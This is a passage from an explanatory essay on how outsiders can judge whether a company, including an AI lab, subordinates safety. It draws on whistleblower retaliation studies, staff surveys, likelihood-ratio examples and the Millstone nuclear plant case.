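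Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), a consulting firm, quotes the study's best-known figure from an early version. In 82 percent of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee alleged being fired, quitting under duress or having their responsibilities significantly altered. Employees exposed about 18 percent of 216 frauds, so the 82 percent figure is based on at most about 40 cases. Fulcrum Inquiry also points out that because the frauds were so large, several employees at each company must have known about at least part of the fraud. Most of them never became whistleblowers.

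### Why the retaliation rates differ

| Who was in the sample | What counted as retaliation | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employees who became known as the source of a report, 2010 | A reprisal or threat by management, as the employee saw it | 36% |
| Employees of US companies who reported misconduct, 2023 | Whatever the employee perceived as retaliation | 49% |
| Named employees who exposed a major corporate fraud, 1996–2004 | Firing, quitting under duress or significantly altered responsibilities, as the employee alleged | 82% |

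The fraud study used the narrowest definition but found the highest rate, so the definitions can't explain the difference in rates. Much of that difference comes from how people got into each sample.

A company that listens to an early internal warning may stop a fraud before it becomes a scandal. The employee who gave the warning then never appears in a study of scandals, even if the company promoted them. Punishment can also lead to publicity, because somebody who has lost a job has less to fear from going to a journalist or a lawyer, and may need to sue to recover lost pay. Famous whistleblowers are therefore more likely to have suffered than whistleblowers in general.

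The people in the fraud study also posed a greater threat to their employers than the federal employees did, since exposing a major fraud may put executives in prison. Most of the federal employees who had seen wrongdoing said the worst of it was some form of waste, and only 4.6 percent said it was a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. *The Negative Health Effects of External Whistleblowing* notes that people who report to an outside body suffer more extensive or more extreme retaliation than those who report internally. This may be partly because many of them had already angered their managers by reporting internally.

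Random surveys of current staff have the opposite bias because they miss people who have already left. The Merit Systems Protection Board was puzzled that anyone in its sample claimed to have been fired, since a fired employee could be included only after getting the job back or finding another federal job. The true rate among federal employees could therefore be higher than 36 percent.

A safety researcher who tries to stop the release of an AI model doesn't closely resemble either group. The objection is more threatening than a complaint about wasted office supplies, but unlike the fraud cases, most such objections stay inside the company. The 82 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to everyone who disagrees with a manager about safety, though a dissenter who threatens a major product may face more than the average risk.

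### Silence where nobody has been punished

Fear of reprisal is only one reason for silence. The Merit Systems Protection Board asked all its 2010 respondents what would influence their decision to report wrongdoing. The most common concern, at 74 percent, was whether they had enough proof. The belief that nothing would be done was cited by 54 percent, and 37 percent were concerned that they might be suspended, demoted or fired. The meta-analysis gives reason to distrust these answers because the question was hypothetical. In the 2011 private-sector survey, 46 percent of employees who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet cited fear of retaliation.

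The management researchers James Detert and Amy Edmondson studied where such fears come from. They interviewed nearly 200 people at a large high-technology company, and about half said they did not feel safe speaking up. Few could point to a punishment they had witnessed, but some repeated old stories about a colleague who had said something critical in a meeting and was soon gone.

In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson identified five beliefs that led people to censor themselves:

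- The boss probably feels attached to the way things are done now, and will take criticism of it personally.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Going over the boss's head is disloyal.
- Challenging the boss in front of others will embarrass them.
- Speaking up damages a person's career.

People may pick up these beliefs from earlier jobs, or from parents and teachers, and apply them to a new boss without checking whether they fit. In later surveys by Detert and Edmondson, people who held these beliefs more strongly kept quiet more often, and other known influences did not fully account for the link. The belief that going over the boss's head is disloyal is also consistent with Rodney Rocha's unsent email about the Columbia photographs.

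In *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical paper, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken placed more of the responsibility on managers. They argued that many managers fear negative feedback and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers tend to centralize decisions and give staff few ways to raise criticism. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous, even if nobody has suffered for it. In a later study with Patricia Hewlin, they interviewed 40 employees, and 85 percent recalled feeling unable at least once to raise an important issue with a boss.

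Silence is therefore weak evidence that an organization has punished anyone, but better evidence of how hard managers have tried to hear objections, because they can counter most of these beliefs without waiting for a case of retaliation. They can ask junior staff for their doubts before a decision, accept concerns without proof, and tell people what changed as a result. If a company knows that its staff keep quiet and does none of this, its claim to want dissent is hard to believe.

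### What surveys of AI staff can show

Staff at AI companies have additional reasons to keep quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that employees may be less honest as a group when they all stand to gain from a model's release or a rise in the company's value. It adds that some may worry about breaking their confidentiality agreements by talking to an outside reviewer.

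Movchan Agency surveyed AI workers and published the results on its own blog in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). Of those surveyed, 82 percent said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

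The question covered concerns about a product's accuracy or capabilities as well as its safety, and a single occasion was enough to count. Somebody who kept quiet in a meeting may also have told a manager privately afterward. "AI workers" is a broad term that covers both programmers who add chatbots to shopping sites and people who test frontier models for dangerous behavior. Without the sample size, recruitment method and a breakdown by employer, readers can infer very little about OpenAI or Anthropic from the 82 percent figure.

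The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed a survey for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI about what concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels exist. AIWI developed it with Coventry University and promises not to record IP addresses. The survey includes trivial questions that only an insider could be expected to answer, to exclude impostors. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results.

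Those results will have limits too. Staff choose whether to take part, so the survey may attract people with a grievance and miss the most frightened, who may not trust any promise of anonymity. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare companies. The survey could reveal obstacles common across the industry, but job applicants won't be able to use it to find out which company is safest for dissenters.

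Interviews give more detail about fewer people. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a 2025 campaign post, says that many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using it, rather than dismissal. The post doesn't establish how common such answers are, and the campaign had reason to highlight them because it wanted companies to publish their policies. But the second insider's prediction closely matches the federal survey, in which shunning and poor appraisals were far more common than firing.

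Many insiders who do speak to the press also remain unnamed. AIWI has documented 22 cases of insiders raising concerns about AI, 16 of them anonymous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. If most of those sources were employees, that one article drew on about as many worried insiders as AIWI has documented in total.

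### What an outsider can ask for

Investors, legislators, journalists and job applicants can ask a company for evidence about dissenters they never hear from. Four kinds of evidence are especially useful, and each covers dissenters the others miss.

Anonymous staff surveys are the only direct way to count people who kept quiet. An outside body should run them and ask about actual events: whether people saw a safety problem in the past year, whom they told, and what happened next. The company should publish the response rate, along with separate results for safety teams that are large enough to protect individuals' anonymity. If 60 percent of staff respond and 10 percent of them say they hid a concern, the true share of all staff who did so could be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent, because nobody knows what the others would have said.

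Companies should report the outcomes of safety concerns along with the total number, because a total alone can rise from more trust or more danger, as it did at Boeing. They should say how many concerns led to a change, how many they judged mistaken, how many people got a written answer and how many later complained of retaliation. These figures would show successes that now go unnoticed. The Future of Life Institute already asks AI companies 16 questions about whistleblowing and could ask for these figures in its next survey.

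In exit interviews, former employees can describe treatment that surveys of current staff miss. They are likely to speak more freely if the interviewer is from outside the company, several months have passed since they left, and they have a written release from any non-disparagement agreement. The interviewer should ask everyone, including people who left for a better salary, whether they ever held back a safety concern. Otherwise, the interviews will overrepresent those who resigned in protest.

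**Audits of closed cases.** An outside auditor picks a random sample of the safety concerns the company considers settled, so the company can't supply only its best examples. For each one, the auditor compares the original warning with the reply and checks the engineering records to see whether anything changed. The auditor should also compare the pay, ratings and duties of the person who raised the concern with those of similar colleagues over at least a year. OpenAI's policy provides for a check 30 to 45 days after some investigations close, which could easily be too early to catch a bad annual appraisal.

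Companies have a legitimate reason to hesitate over audits. *Third-party compliance reviews* warns that a record showing that managers knew of a danger and did not respond properly could help prove negligence in court. Publishing only totals and a short conclusion would reduce that risk but not remove it, because a court could still demand the auditor's files.

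## How much weight the evidence can bear

Until audits like these are allowed, outsiders have to judge companies from a handful of public cases. Readers can use the *likelihood ratio* to decide how much each case should count. This is the probability of an observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true.

The numbers in this example are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. Of 200 companies, half subordinate safety, meaning that it usually gives way when it conflicts with money or the schedule, and half put it first. Outsiders see a dissenter punished at 30 of the companies that subordinate safety and at 10 of those that put it first, so the likelihood ratio is 30 percent divided by 10 percent, or 3. Of the 40 companies seen punishing a dissenter, 30 subordinate safety, so seeing a company punish one raises the probability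 that it subordinates safety from 50 to 75 percent.

The other 160 companies have no visible punishment, and 70 of them subordinate safety. Seeing no punishment therefore lowers the probability that a company subordinates safety only from 50 to about 44 percent. A clean record is weak evidence because most companies have one, whether or not they subordinate safety.

| Illustrative observation | Chance if the company subordinates safety | Chance if it puts safety first | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it subordinates safety, starting from 50% |
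|---|---|---|---|---|
| One punishment | 30% | 10% | 3 | 75% |
| No punishment | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 44% |
| Three punishments, treated as independent | 2.7% | 0.1% | 27 | 96% |
| One punishment, if punishment is common everywhere | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 56% |

The result depends heavily on the inputs. A reader who started at 20 percent would reach only 43 percent after one punishment. Retaliation seems to be common in ordinary workplaces, so 10 percent may be too low an estimate of its rate at companies that put safety first. A disputed dismissal should count for less than a documented reprisal, since people dismissed by companies that put safety first sometimes contest the reason too.

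### Linked cases and company size

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the cases are independent. Three independent punishments, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 27. But OpenAI's dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni came out of one investigation, so whatever drove one decision, whether a real leak or a grudge, probably influenced the other two, and together they count as little more than one observation. If the two extra dismissals each multiplied the odds by 1.2 instead of 3, the probability would be 81 percent rather than 96. The complaints at Boeing are closer to independent, because they came from different factories and years.

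Large companies will also have more disputes than small ones, even if they treat people the same way. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of getting into a public dispute with the company over safety. A company with *n* employees then has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of at least one dispute in a year, which is 26 percent for 300 employees and 95 percent for 3,000.

Suppose the rate of disputes per employee is three times as high at companies that subordinate safety as at those that put it first. Among companies with 300 staff, 59 percent of those that subordinate safety would have at least one dispute in a given year, against 26 percent of those that put it first, so a dispute is informative. Among companies with 3,000 staff, nearly all of both kinds would have at least one, so a dispute would barely change the odds. At that size the number of disputes is more informative, since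 companies that subordinate safety would average nine a year and those that put it first would average three.

### Does the treatment of dissent predict what goes wrong?

Ideally, researchers would follow companies that punished safety dissenters and similar companies that did not, and compare their later accidents. The closest studies measure related things, such as how many internal reports a company receives or whether staff think their managers care about safety.

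Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million reports submitted through internal systems at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. Welch wrote in Security Magazine that the reports dated from 2004 to 2017 and came from NAVEX Global, which sells such systems. According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research center, companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines.

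The effects were modest. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stubben and Welch gave figures from a 2018 draft. They compared companies whose use of their internal whistleblowing systems differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one that only a sixth of companies exceed. The heavier user had 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 percent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 percent. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

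Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. The severity of a company's problems can't explain this, because serious wrongdoing would have increased both. Good management might explain it, since a well-run company may encourage reports and also give people fewer reasons to sue. Stubben and Welch did find that companies with weaker corporate governance used their reporting systems less. A company that hears of a grievance early can also settle it privately, which prevents a lawsuit without necessarily preventing the harm. The reports covered harassment and theft as well as workplace safety, and the number of reports doesn't show how managers treated the people who made them.

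*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) has a stronger design but a narrower subject. It compares companies whose employees had made whistleblower allegations with control companies. Financial misreporting fell at the accused companies and stayed lower for at least two years. This suggests that speaking up can change what a company does, although the fall may have been due more to the scrutiny that followed the allegations.

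#### Safety climate and accidents

Safety climate is employees' view of how much their organization values safety. *Workplace Safety*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley and colleagues, found an average correlation of −0.39 across six studies between an organization's safety climate and its accidents and injuries. Differences in climate therefore account for about 15 percent of the variation in accidents and injuries.

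Some of this link may arise because people think worse of their managers after seeing a colleague hurt. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated studies that counted injuries after surveying staff from studies that counted them before. For whole groups and organizations, climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries, and injuries correlated at −0.29 with later climate. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found the stronger link in studies that surveyed staff first, so it is unclear which direction matters more.

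Beus and colleagues also estimated that the correlation between safety climate and later injuries mostly ranged from −0.65 to 0.18 across settings, which includes zero. Of the aspects of climate they examined, employees' belief that management was committed to safety predicted injuries most consistently.

Injury counts are unreliable too. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries, partly because they fear discipline. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites research that found more underreporting where the safety climate was poor. If so, the worst employers look safer than they are, and studies understate the link between safety climate and injuries.

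The study closest to the treatment of dissenters comes from nuclear power. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) analyzed a 2010 survey of 2,876 people at 63 US nuclear sites, 97 percent of those operating. Six of the questions measured willingness to raise concerns, such as whether people were afraid to report their own mistakes to a supervisor. Sites where staff were more willing to speak up had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns that year (a correlation of −0.29) and the next (−0.31). Their staff also took fewer allegations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the next year (−0.38), which supports treating tips to a regulator as a sign that people distrust internal channels.

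Willingness to raise concerns had no significant correlation with the rate of workplace accidents. It also did not significantly predict any outcome once Morrow and colleagues accounted for eight other aspects of safety culture. But the aspects were closely related and there were only 63 sites, so a real effect would have been hard to detect. They drew no conclusion about cause, and they tested about 200 correlations between aspects and outcomes, so around ten could have looked significant by chance.

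Studies that test a deliberate change are better evidence of cause. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022) reviewed 100 studies, 16 of them randomized trials. Efforts to improve safety climate, such as leadership training and feedback, had modest effects over short periods. Engineering changes that removed or controlled the hazard were more effective. An organization can therefore prevent many injuries without changing how its managers treat critics, and it may leave a hazard in place even if they treat critics well.

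### Millstone

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regarded the treatment of employees at the Millstone nuclear plant in Waterford, Connecticut, as a safety problem in itself. Northeast Utilities ran three reactors there through a subsidiary. Its managers had recognized many of the plant's cultural problems by August 1991, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997). From 1993, the NRC fined the company three times for discriminating against employees who had raised concerns.

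The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) cites a finding by the company's own reviewers that managers "tended to punish rather than reward employees who raised safety concerns". It also cites a review of ten years of cases by NRC staff, who counted an average of 42 allegations a year to the agency and found that employees believed managers responsible for discrimination had not been properly disciplined.

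In October 1996, with all three reactors shut down, the NRC ordered the company not to restart any of them until it had a plan for handling safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them. The company also had to hire an outside organization, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan.

The plant also had serious technical faults. At one reactor, for example, the company modified the storage pool for used fuel in 1978 and 1988 but left out holes meant to stop water siphoning out through a pipe. It noticed the omission only in 1995. In December 1997 the NRC proposed fines of $2.1 million, the largest penalty it had proposed up to then. The agency said the violations had not harmed the public, but it blamed many of them on managers who neither actively encouraged workers to report safety issues nor acted on the reports they received. Northeast Utilities and its subsidiary later admitted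 breaking safety and environmental laws between 1992 and 1996 and agreed to a $10 million settlement, according to Providence Business News' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*.

The shutdown cost far more than the fines. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis* reports that repairs and replacement power cost the utility millions of dollars a day, and that its share price fell from $26 to less than $8.

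The NRC let one reactor restart in mid-1998. In *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, Travers (1999), the agency's most senior staff manager, recommended ending the outside oversight. Travers reported that allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially over the previous four or five months and that employee surveys remained positive. Commissioner Merrifield voted to accept the recommendation, partly because the company planned further independent audits.

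The overseer's contract barred the firm, Little Harbor Consultants, from working for the company for a year after the oversight ended, which gave it less reason to flatter a possible future client. But Travers did not object when the company proposed to drop the ban and keep the consultants on, because they had been suitably critical for 20 months. That may have been a sensible decision about a good firm, but future overseers might expect the same exception.

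It would have been right to inspect Millstone's equipment because of the 1993 fine. But Millstone is only one plant, and investigators examined it closely because it was in trouble. Weak management could have caused both the equipment failures and the mistreatment of staff. The NRC also ordered an independent check of the plant's engineering in August 1996, so it is unclear how much the better treatment of employees contributed to the recovery.

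Some NRC commissioners thought the agency had overreacted, while a Connecticut state council on nuclear energy faulted both the utility and the NRC for failing to respond properly to employees' concerns.

The NRC's own record is also a problem for the test. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) says the agency has "admirably" protected nuclear workers' freedom to raise concerns for decades, despite the fear of reprisal among its own staff. An organization can apparently frighten its dissenters and still do safety work that its critics respect.

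### When companies know about the test

A company that knows outsiders are watching how it treats dissenters can improve what they see without changing its priorities.

The easiest way for a company to look receptive to dissent is to open a hotline. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 4,052 organizations that received 2.37 million reports, so having a hotline hardly distinguishes a company from its competitors. Companies can also manipulate the number of reports. NAVEX Global (2018) describes executives who made it their goal to receive none, which is easy if staff don't know about the system or don't feel comfortable using it. A company whose investors had read Stubben and Welch, and so took a high count as a good sign, might instead encourage trivial reports.

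A large safety program can be just as misleading. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, cites the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio as an employer with safety systems, and warns that even elaborate systems may have little effect. In 2005 the NRC fined the plant's owner $5.45 million for running the reactor for nearly two years with extensive damage to the top of the reactor vessel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #28*. That was more than twice the Millstone fine.

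A company can also pay a punished dissenter a generous settlement. If the agreement requires silence, the public may never hear about the punishment or the hazard, so it is useful to know whether the person can still talk about the hazard.

Managers can sideline a dissenter without appearing to punish them, for example by promoting a safety engineer to a post with a better title but no say over releases. An outsider can tell this from a real promotion only by knowing which decisions the engineer could influence before and after the move.

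Hiring people who already agree is the hardest tactic to detect because it leaves no dissenters to punish. A company can reject applicants who have criticized its products, or attract people who think the risks are worth taking. Either way, it may go years without a dispute. One warning sign is that outside evaluators keep finding serious hazards that nobody inside has raised.

Managers can also prevent dissent by telling fewer people about problems. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a theoretical model by Zheng and Lin Nan in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it outside the company. In the model, whistleblowing rewards that are too large can lead managers to share less, so fewer people report problems and serious ones go unresolved. A company that lost investors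 over every public dispute might have a similar reason to keep its staff uninformed.

Employees can take advantage of the test too. Someone who expects to be fired for poor work can raise a safety concern first, so that the firing looks like retaliation.

In the illustrative example, suppose these tactics cut visible punishment from 30 to 12 percent of the companies that subordinate safety, while the figure for companies that put safety first stays at 10 percent. Seeing a punishment would raise the probability that a company subordinates safety from 50 to only 55 percent, and seeing none would lower it to 49, so the test would be almost worthless. Some of the pretense would still help, since a critic whom a company keeps in a real job for appearances can find faults.

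### Delays, budgets and commitments

| Evidence | Why it is useful | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed launches | They cost revenue and are hard to fake. | The product may not have been ready, or outsiders may have forced the delay. |
| Safety budgets | Outsiders can compare them with past years and with other spending. | "Safety" may include ordinary product work, and the staff who get the money may have no influence. |
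| Kept commitments | The company made the promise before it knew the cost. | Keeping it may have cost nothing so far, or the company may have weakened the wording. |
| Treatment of dissenters | It can reveal private decisions, and it affects whether others speak up. | Cases are few, the facts are often in dispute, and companies can hide them. |

A costly delay that no outsider demanded is usually better evidence of a company's priorities than one disputed dismissal. Suppose, again for illustration, that outsiders see such a delay at 5 percent of companies that subordinate safety and 25 percent of those that put it first. If a company that has punished one dissenter also chose such a delay, the probability that it subordinates safety falls from 75 to 38 percent.

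After a public disaster, companies are likely to delay a release whether or not they put safety first, so a delay is weak evidence of their priorities. If 80 percent of companies that subordinate safety delayed, and 90 percent of those that put it first, a delay would lower the probability that a company subordinates safety only from 75 to 73 percent. OpenAI was under this kind of pressure when it delayed Astra after the Hugging Face breach.

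Budgets are most informative when a company promised a specific amount in advance, as OpenAI did with the computing power that its Superalignment team reportedly never received. Growth in a safety budget means less, because the rest of the company may have grown faster. Executive pay can be a useful check, since executives who are rewarded mainly for goals other than safety have a reason to put those goals first.

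A commitment tests an organization's priorities only once keeping it means giving up something the organization wants. If a company promises to pause development when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, outsiders learn little until a model reaches that level. They should then check whether the company paused and whether it had recently raised the threshold.

Other evidence of an organization's priorities should outweigh its treatment of dissenters when that evidence concerns the same hazard and shows the organization making a real sacrifice without outside pressure. It should also carry more weight when the evidence about dissenters consists only of one disputed case, or of a clean record at a company too small to have had many disputes.

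How a company treats dissenters matters more when it controls most of the other evidence. Executives can delay a launch only over dangers somebody has told them about. If staff are afraid to speak, a company can have an excellent record of acting on reports while other hazards go unreported. Outsiders, too, often rely on insiders to reveal broken promises.

A well-documented pattern of reprisals is a reason to distrust a company's favorable evidence about itself. At Millstone, the NRC required outside checks rather than accept the company's word that it had fixed its equipment. One group of outsiders had to check the engineering, and another had to oversee how the company treated its staff.
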